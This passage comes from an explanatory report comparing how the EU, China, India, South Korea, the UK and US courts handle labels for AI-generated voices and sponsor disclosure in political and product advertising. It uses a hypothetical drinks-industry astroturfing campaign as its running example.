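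These marks would not identify the sponsor. The European Commission interprets data protection law as barring providers from processing information about a recording's creator in order to mark it. The Commission's guidelines exempt some people from marking, including those with disabilities who use assistive software to speak their own words. By contrast, the US telephone rules treat such a person's voice as artificial.

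### The sponsor's name on an issue ad

Regulation (EU) 2024/900 covers much more political persuasion than US election law does. It treats a message as political advertising if it comes from a political actor and is not purely private or commercial. It also covers messages from others that are "liable and designed" to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or a legislative or regulatory process. In either case, the message normally has to involve payment, in-house work or a campaign. People who express political opinions in a personal capacity are exempt.

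If the drinks group paid a podcast to run the bus driver's recording while a national parliament was considering a bottle deposit, the recording would be political advertising even if it named no politician. The podcast would have to present it with a label containing:

- a statement that it is a political ad
- the sponsor's name, and that of any organisation that ultimately controls the sponsor
- the election, referendum or legislative process it concerns
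- a statement that the advertiser used personal data to target it, if so
- a fuller transparency notice, or directions to one.

The second item deals with front groups better than the US rules do. If three bottling companies controlled "Fair Drinks" through a trade association, the label would have to name the association as well as Fair Drinks. The fuller notice also includes how much the sponsor spent and where the money came from.

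Advertisers can use personal data to target political ads online only if they collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to that use. They can't profile people by sensitive characteristics such as religion or health. The notice must explain the main targeting criteria and disclose whether an AI system helped choose the audience, but the regulation doesn't require it to disclose whether an AI system produced the voice.

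The publisher is responsible for the label, while the sponsor must declare that the ad is political and supply accurate information. National authorities can impose fines of up to 6% of annual income, budget or worldwide turnover.

The regulation is harder to apply to forty clips posted from free accounts. Its definition covers in-house work and organised campaigns, so unpaid distribution doesn't automatically exempt a sponsor. But a platform that hosts an ordinary upload hasn't sold an ad, and it may not know that an agency made the clip.

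### Google and Meta stopped selling political ads

Two of the largest online advertising companies chose to stop running political ads in the EU. Google announced in November 2024 that it would do so before the regulation took full effect, objecting that its definition of political advertising was too broad and that the rules would be hard to carry out. Meta announced its decision in July 2025, calling the requirements unworkable, and stopped accepting ads about politics, elections and social issues in the EU that October.

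The withdrawal makes paid astroturfing on those platforms harder, but it also affects campaigners who would have complied. For example, the recycling charity can no longer buy a clearly labelled Facebook ad supporting a bottle bill. Both sides can still publish ordinary posts, which favours whoever has more followers or is willing to use fake ones. Those posts don't appear in the public archives that researchers use to look up advertisers.

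Google and Meta compared the cost of complying with the revenue from a small part of their business, so their decisions are not evidence that compliance was impossible. Other publishers can still sell political ads with the required labels.

### Fake customers under EU consumer law

In product advertising, the EU banned traders from posing as consumers long before the AI Act. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lists this among the practices that are always unfair, so an authority doesn't have to prove that it affected anyone's decision to buy. Since May 2022, the list has also included submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews or endorsements to promote products.

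An ad with the two invented customers who praised a sleep supplement would probably break both this ban and US rules, even with an AI label. Reed Smith considers that leaving out the label could also be a misleading omission under consumer law.

National authorities enforce these bans. When several countries act together against a widespread violation, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in those countries. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has similar bans, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

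Like US endorsement law, the directive covers the promotion and sale of products, so it wouldn't apply to the bus driver's recording about a bottle deposit.

### Labels people can hear in China and India

China and India avoid the EU's argument over the word "existing" because their rules don't require a synthetic voice to resemble a particular person.

| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025 | Amended IT rules, in force since 20 February 2026 |
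| Trigger | AI-generated content, including synthetic human voices | Audio or video that seems real and is likely to pass for a natural person or a real event |
| Audio label | A spoken notice or rhythmic sound at the start, end or a suitable point in between, or a notice beside the player | A prominent spoken disclosure before the content |
| Hidden mark | Data identifying the content as AI-made and the company that provided the service | Permanent data or an identifier, where technically feasible |
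| Who is responsible | AI services, platforms and users who publish the content | Online services that help create the content, large social media platforms and their users |
| Enforcement | Internet regulators and other authorities, under existing laws | A platform can lose its legal protection from liability for users' posts |

China's technical standard specifies the rhythmic sound as short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". The sound is brief and works in any language, but listeners have to know what it means.

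Chinese platforms must also check uploads for hidden data. They label a clip as AI-generated if they find such data, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected if they detect other signs. The last category will include some real recordings because detectors often mistake genuine speech for AI-generated speech.

A Chinese speech company can supply audio without an audible label if the customer asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling. The company must then keep records of the request for at least six months. Listeners would never see these records, but they could help investigators trace forty invented voices to one customer.

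India requires large social media platforms to ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check their answers with technical tools and label synthetic clips. An October 2025 draft would have required an audio label during the first tenth of a recording. The final rules require only a prominent disclosure at the start, so anyone who begins listening later can miss it. The rules apply to online intermediaries, so they don't cover a radio station's own broadcasts.

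In October 2025 the Election Commission of India also told parties and candidates to label AI-generated election campaign material and to name whoever was responsible for it in the metadata or caption. These are two of the disclosures a listener needs, but a name placed there is easy to miss when the clip is only audio.

### South Korea bans what other countries label

South Korea's election law forbids campaigning with realistic AI-made sound, images or video during the 90 days before an election. The ban has been in force since January 2024. It covers invented people as well as imitations of real ones, so a campaign could not use an AI-generated bus driver to ask for votes, even with a label. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won, about $35,000. Before the 90-day period, a campaign may use such material if it discloses that AI created it.

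The National Election Commission found 129 suspected violations in the first three weeks, from January 29 to February 16, 2024. This figure doesn't measure how many voters heard or believed the material.

A ban is easier to enforce than a labelling rule because officials don't have to judge whether a disclaimer was clear enough. But a ban also stops honest uses. For example, a candidate who has lost her voice to illness could have trouble campaigning with software that speaks for her.

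South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, also applies outside elections. It requires companies that offer AI products or services to disclose their use of generative AI to users and to identify realistic synthetic sound, images and video. An advertiser that only uses a speech company's tool generally doesn't have this duty, so the listener may never receive the notice. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. In December 2025, the government also announced plans to make advertisers label AI-generated ads.

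### Names but no AI labels in the UK

Since November 2023, the UK's Elections Act 2022 has required digital campaign material to carry an imprint stating who is promoting it and on whose behalf. The rule covers paid material that aims to influence support for parties, candidates, elected officials or referendum outcomes, whoever publishes it. Unpaid posts need an imprint only if they come from certain groups, such as parties, candidates and registered campaigners, and concern matters such as an election or referendum.

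The imprint gives the promoter's name and address, and those of anyone the promoter is acting for, but it does not have to disclose that a voice is AI-generated. It must be part of the material where reasonably practicable, and an audio version must be audible. Failing to include it is a criminal offence punishable by a fine, and the police and the Electoral Commission share enforcement.

A paid podcast ad that opposes a bottle bill without supporting or attacking any politician or party would probably need no imprint. The same ad could not run on British commercial radio, because the Communications Act 2003 bans political advertising there, including ads that try to influence legislation.

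### One clip in five places

Suppose the drinks group pays to run the bus driver's recording on podcasts in each of these places. The recording is new, and the group's agency made it with a commercial speech tool.

| Place | AI label, if he opposes a bottle bill | Sponsor's name, if he opposes a bottle bill | If he instead asks people to vote for a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Yes | Both |
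| China | Yes | Not under the labelling rules | No separate rule in the labelling measures |
| India | Yes, on services the IT rules cover | Not under the IT rules | AI label, and the responsible party's name if a party or candidate publishes it |
| South Korea | Generally not from the advertiser | Not under these two laws | Banned for 90 days before the vote, AI label earlier |
| United Kingdom | No | Probably not | Sponsor only |

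Only the EU would require the bottle-bill clip to carry both an AI label and the sponsor's name, though a court that read "existing persons" literally could decide that the AI label isn't required. The sponsor's name would be required either way, because Regulation 2024/900 applies to human and synthetic voices alike and would still apply if forty actors read the same scripts.

An EU version might open with "This voice is AI-generated. Political advertisement. Sponsor: Fair Drinks, controlled by the Drinks Industry Federation. Concerns the bottle deposit bill. Full notice at fairdrinks dot org." At 150 words a minute, those 26 words take about 10 seconds, or a third of a 30-second ad. A listener who heard them all could still believe the federation had found a real bus driver and used software to read his words.

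## How far can US law compel disclosure?

A US legislature can usually make an advertiser add a true statement to a commercial ad and can often make a sponsor name itself in an election ad. Issue campaigns such as the drinks group's are harder to regulate. The First Amendment protects a speaker's choice of what to leave out as well as what to say, so the government must justify requiring even an accurate label. Courts use three main tests for these rules, and the outcome of a lawsuit over AI labels often depends on which one applies.

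### Three tests for compulsory statements

Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech as little as possible. Courts generally apply this test to laws that single out speech by subject or viewpoint, and often to laws that make people deliver a message they would otherwise omit. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past gifts had reached charities. Although the figures were true, the Court reasoned that a donor who disliked them might hang up before the fundraiser could explain, and that the state could publish the figures itself.

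Exacting scrutiny, a more forgiving test, comes from election law. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court upheld rules that made campaigns report their donors and spending. It reasoned that the reports inform voters, deter corruption and help the government enforce contribution limits. A disclosure rule passes the test if it has a "substantial relation" to a sufficiently important interest. The Court limited the reporting duty for independent spenders to express advocacy in order to protect discussion of issues.

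In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), eight of the nine justices upheld sponsor disclaimers on political ads, even as the Court freed corporations to spend money on elections. The ads promoted a film attacking Hillary Clinton and did not ask for votes. The Court reasoned that a disclaimer stops nobody from speaking, and that voters have an interest in knowing who is talking about a candidate shortly before an election. *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) tightened the test by requiring disclosure rules to be narrowly tailored, though they need not be the least restrictive option.

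The most lenient test applies to required factual disclosures in commercial ads. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Court ruled in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) that Ohio could require him to disclose this. Advertisers have little constitutional interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services, so the rule only had to be reasonably related to preventing deception and avoid being unduly burdensome.

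*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limits that test. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, including ones that opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. Unlicensed centres also won, although their notice stated a plain fact about themselves, that they had no licensed medical provider. The Court found that California had shown only hypothetical harm and that the notice was too burdensome. For example, a billboard reading "Choose Life" might have needed a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages.

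### Does an invented voice have a right to anonymity?

Constitutional rights belong to people and organisations, so the drinks group's AI-generated bus driver has no right to anonymity, though the people who created him may have one.

The leading case began in 1988, when Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio. The state fined her $100 because some of the leaflets lacked her name and address. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the law behind the fine. The Court reasoned that the name of a private citizen whom they don't know does little to help readers judge a leaflet, and that Ohio already had laws against campaign falsehoods. It distinguished *Buckley* partly because a spending report reveals less about a person than her name on an unpopular argument does.

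McIntyre wrote the leaflets herself but signed some of them "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". This was a very mild form of astroturfing, and she still won. Her case gives the drinks group only weak support, though, because her signature described no particular people, and the Court was deciding whether Ohio could demand her name, not whether she had misled anyone about how many people agreed with her.

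Inventing supporters gives listeners false information, whereas withholding a sponsor's name leaves information out. A law can address the false information without requiring sponsors to name themselves. For example, it could require the disclosure "The speakers in this ad are invented," which a sponsor could make while staying anonymous.

The strength of a sponsor's own claim to anonymity depends on who the sponsor is. A resident who criticises her employer has good reason to stay anonymous. Since *Buckley*, courts have allowed exemptions from disclosure for groups that can show a reasonable probability of threats, harassment or reprisals against their supporters. An association of bottling companies could object to being named, but it would probably struggle to show such a risk.

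### The four disclosures under the three tests

No court has ruled on a disclosure rule written for invented supporters, so the entries below are forecasts based on related cases. They apply to a rule that requires the sponsor itself to add a short label.

| Disclosure | Product ad | Candidate or ballot-measure ad | Ad about a bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-origin | Probably valid | Unsettled | Doubtful |
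| Sponsor | Valid | Usually valid for paid ads by organised groups | Unsettled |
| Connection | Valid where listeners would otherwise be misled | Plausible | Plausible but weaker |
| Purpose | Valid for sales calls | Doubtful | Doubtful |

An AI-origin label on a product ad is a factual statement about the ad, so it is close to the kind of disclosure that *Zauderer* allows the government to require. California's new synthetic performer label could still face a challenge because it also covers synthetic narrators that don't deceive anyone, though some courts accept reasons other than preventing deception for requiring disclosure. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court refused to block another California AI transparency law, which requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. The AI company xAI has appealed.

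A state that required AI-origin labels on political ads would have to explain what the labels achieve. A sponsor could argue that they achieve nothing, citing Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that such labels barely affect persuasion. The state could answer that informing voters is worthwhile even if they don't change their minds. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court accepted that reasoning for disclosing sponsors' names, without requiring proof that the names affected votes.

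Sponsor disclosure has the most legal precedent. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, declined to block a San Francisco rule that makes ballot-measure ads name their top donors and, if any of those donors are committees, the largest donors to those committees. For ads about bills, the closest Supreme Court precedent is *United States v. Harriss* (1954), which upheld a law requiring paid lobbyists to report who funded them. The Court wanted legislators to be able to recognise special interests "masquerading as proponents of the public weal", and it read the law to cover artificially stimulated letter campaigns. But the law in *Harriss* required reports to Congress, and a spoken label is a heavier burden because it takes time from the message.

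A footnote in *Riley* supports connection disclosure. Although the Court rejected North Carolina's rule that fundraisers tell donors what percentage of donations went to charity, it wrote that a state could require fundraisers to disclose their professional status. That disclosure keeps donors from mistaking a paid caller for a volunteer, much as disclosing that a sponsor made up the bus driver would keep listeners from mistaking him for a real citizen. The analogy is imperfect because fundraisers collect money, which gives the state a more familiar interest in preventing fraud.

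Purpose disclosure is routine in selling, and the FTC's telemarketing rule requires sellers to disclose promptly that a call's purpose is to sell something. In political persuasion, the best evidence for purpose disclosure is that the purpose card in the British experiment halved the chatbot's effect, but a campaign would cite the same result as proof that the government was making it argue against itself. A plain sentence about the caller's aim would be easier to defend than the full card.

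### What happened to the AI election laws?

| Law | What it does | Result so far | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Bans deceptive AI media about candidates and elections, and requires labels on satire | A judge barred enforcement against the plaintiffs in August 2025 | It restricts too much protected speech, its label is too large and its terms are vague |
| California AB 2655 | Makes large platforms police such media | The same judge blocked it in August 2025 | It conflicts with a federal law protecting platforms |
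| Hawaii Act 191 | Bans deceptive media in election ads unless labelled | A judge struck it down in January 2026 | Less restrictive remedies exist, and its terms are vague |
| Montana SB 25 | Requires labels on certain AI election ads, mainly negative ones | A judge barred enforcement against the plaintiffs in September 2026 | It probably violates the First Amendment |
| Minnesota's deepfake law | Bans deepfakes meant to influence an election, if made without the depicted person's consent | Still in force | No court has decided whether it is constitutional |

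The California cases began with Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies under the name Mr Reagan. In July 2024 he posted a mock campaign ad in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom condemned the video and signed both California laws that September, and Kohls sued the same day.

In *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections, but struck down the law because it went much further than that interest required. It punished content that was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate but not content that helped one, and it let almost any recipient sue. Mendez suggested narrower options, such as covering only lies about when and where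 to vote, or allowing only candidates who were actually harmed to sue. The state's lawyer couldn't tell him whether the law covered the Harris video, which helped persuade him that the law was too vague.

The label was a separate problem. Parody videos had to carry a disclaimer throughout, in text at least as large as any other text in the video, according to an earlier ruling in the case quoted in Techdirt's *Court Quickly Rejects California’s Deepfake Law As Blatantly Unconstitutional*. On many of Kohls's videos, the disclaimer would have filled the screen. AB 2839 had a satire exemption, although *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* attributes the California and Hawaii rulings to missing exemptions for satire. Mendez objected to the exemption's terms, writing that a compulsory label "would kill the joke".

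When California offered to drop the size requirement, Mendez replied that the remaining rule would require labels on satire but not on serious attempts at deception. He rejected the law's spoken disclaimer for audio for a similar reason, because it applied only to candidates who portrayed themselves. He therefore did not have to decide whether a short spoken label on all deceptive audio would be valid.

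There is no fixed limit on how much of an ad a label may occupy. Mendez cited a 2019 case in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a San Francisco health warning that would have taken up 20% of an ad for sugary drinks. Yet in *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court upheld a spoken disclaimer of about four seconds, and two of the group's ads lasted only ten seconds:

4 ÷ 10 = 40% of the ad

The label's purpose partly explains the difference. San Francisco's own evidence suggested that a smaller warning would have worked, whereas it is hard to name a sponsor aloud in much less than four seconds.

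Mendez also ruled that any law compelling noncommercial speech faces strict scrutiny, even if its aim is transparency. That ruling is in tension with *Citizens United* and the San Francisco donor case, in which the Ninth Circuit applied exacting scrutiny to disclaimers on political ads. His view is easier to defend for parody, where the label interrupts a joke, than for an ad meant to make people believe its speakers are real.

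In Hawaii, Judge Shanlyn Park ruled for the Babylon Bee, a satirical website. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes her finding that the state could answer false media with facts, teach people to recognise deepfakes and use existing laws such as those against defamation. Hawaii's expert objected that education costs more than a ban, but Park held that a state can't restrict speech to save money.

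Montana's case matters most for disclosure rules because the law required a label without banning anything. In KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*, the law's sponsor, state senator Janet Ellis, said it "just requires disclosure". Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, had sent mailers with AI images of state legislators. According to *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026) by Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents both him and Kohls, some showed candidates holding pride flags, and one criticised a vote on gas taxes by showing a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump.

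MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) explains that the law required a label on AI content depicting a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation "or otherwise deceive a voter". A critical cartoon might therefore have needed a label, while a flattering deepfake that deceived nobody did not. Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (2026) reports that Judge Susan Watters's order protects only Bartel and his political committee. The order is preliminary and doesn't establish that a label requirement applying equally to praise and criticism would be unconstitutional.

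Minnesota's ban has survived on procedural grounds. In February 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Kohls could not challenge it because his videos carry a parody label, so nobody could reasonably take them for real. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reports that his co-plaintiff, state legislator Mary Franson, could sue because she had shared the Harris video without a label. The court still refused to block the law for her because she had waited 16 months to challenge it and had voted for it.

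X, the social media company, has also sued Minnesota. In December 2025, a judge ruled that X couldn't rely on the federal platform law in that suit because it hadn't shown that it was likely to spread deepfakes with the intent to influence an election, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X's constitutional claims remain undecided. The appeals court refused to rehear Kohls's case, which is on hold for possible coordination with X's, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's case page *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024, since updated).

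### Why rules for publishers and platforms fail more easily

Judge Mendez ruled against AB 2655 without deciding whether it violated free speech. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally prevents states from holding online services liable for what their users post. X and the other plaintiffs argued that a state therefore can't make platforms police users' deepfakes, and Mendez agreed. According to the judgment published by ADF (2025), a legal group that represented the Babylon Bee, California then promised not to enforce the law against any online service that section 230 covers, so Mendez did not decide the constitutional claims. California appealed in September 2025. The plaintiffs filed their answer in March 2026, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), and the Ninth Circuit appears not to have ruled yet.

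Section 230 would not protect the drinks group, because it wrote the scripts. Nor does it bind Congress, which could amend it.

Publishers also have a constitutional defence. After Russia's interference in the 2016 election, Maryland required large websites, including newspaper sites, to publish the buyer and price of each political ad and to keep records for state inspectors. The Washington Post and other news publishers sued, and in *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019) a federal appeals court ruled that Maryland could not enforce these requirements against them.

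The court relied mostly on practical grounds. Political ads bring publishers little revenue, so extra duties give them a reason to refuse the ads, and Google had already stopped selling them in Maryland. The law was also poorly suited to stopping Russian operatives, who had relied mainly on unpaid posts. The law failed even exacting scrutiny, so the court did not need to decide whether strict scrutiny applied.

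*McManus* doesn't rule out every duty on a publisher. The Supreme Court has long allowed closer regulation of broadcasters because they use scarce public frequencies, so the FCC's rule requiring sponsor announcements on radio is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than a similar rule for podcasts. Neither *McManus* nor section 230 would block a law that required the drinks group to label its own recordings.

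### Federal pressure on state AI laws

A state law can also be invalid because federal law overrides it, which is called preemption. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to discourage state AI laws that conflict with his administration's policy. The order asks the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, according to Wiley's *White House Issues Executive Order to Promote National AI Policy Framework* (2025). It also asks the FTC for a policy statement on how federal law displaces state laws that mandate deceptive conduct in AI models, and it ties some federal broadband money to states' AI laws, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential executive order on a national artificial intelligence policy framework* (2025).

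An executive order can't override a state law by itself, and an agency can do so only with authority from Congress. The request to the FTC rests on the theory that a state deceives people if it makes a model alter truthful output. That theory hardly applies to a label saying a voice is AI-generated, because the label is true and leaves the rest of the recording unchanged. The FCC has clear authority over artificial voices on the telephone, but its authority over the companies that build AI models is much less clear.

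Since then, neither agency appears to have displaced a state rule on AI voices. In June 2026 Wiley was still advising ad makers to follow the state laws, and in July the FCC's calling rules still did not require an AI announcement.

Congress has considered restricting state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a newer House proposal by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). That wording doesn't seem to cover rules about what advertisers must disclose, but it might cover a requirement that speech-synthesis companies watermark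 their output.

A Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Neither proposal appears to have become law. A broadly worded override could remove state AI labeling requirements without replacing them, but a state rule that covered both human actors and synthetic voices would be harder to classify as an AI law.

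### Could a state make sponsors admit that their speakers are invented?

Suppose a state required anyone who pays to distribute a political message to disclose that its speakers are invented whenever reasonable listeners would take them for real supporters. The drinks group could comply by saying "The speakers are not real people". At 150 words a minute, those six words take 2.4 seconds, or 8% of a 30-second ad.

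The courts' reasons for striking down the deepfake laws support this rule. Mendez and Park both pointed to existing remedies such as defamation, which work only if there is a real victim, so nobody can sue on behalf of an invented nurse. Replying with facts also works badly, because the recycling charity can rebut a claim about storage costs but has no way of knowing that the shopkeeper who made it doesn't exist. The sponsor does know, and could disclose that without giving its name or changing its argument. The rule would also bind supporters and opponents of the bottle bill equally, unlike Montana's law.

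A challenger would begin with *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals. A lie does not lose constitutional protection just because it is false. Fraud is unprotected, but it normally involves someone relying on the lie and being harmed as a result, and a listener who is fooled by the invented bus driver has lost no money. Under *NIFLA*, the state would also need evidence of harm, and no published experiment has shown that many invented voices persuade people more than one does.

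Fiction also has a respectable place in politics. In 1993 and 1994, the health insurance industry ran television ads in which actors played Harry and Louise, an invented couple who worried at their kitchen table about President Clinton's health plan. Most viewers probably understood that the couple was fictional, so the rule might not cover the ads, but a cautious sponsor would add the label anyway. Officials would have to judge such cases during a campaign, with opponents filing complaints, as happened to Bartel.

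Limiting the rule to AI voices would make these problems worse. A court could ask why the state had left out actors reading the same scripts. *Citizens United* rejected a similar complaint about disclaimers that applied to broadcasts but not to print, though the complaint would be stronger here. Including actors would make the rule fairer but extend it to more ordinary political storytelling.

A rule that covers actors as well as AI voices and applies only to paid messages would have a better chance in court than any of the laws courts have blocked. It could well survive for ads near an election, where exacting scrutiny is more likely to apply. For an ad about a bill, a court following Mendez would apply strict scrutiny, and the state would probably lose unless it could show that listeners count each invented speaker as a separate supporter and that the label corrects this mistake.
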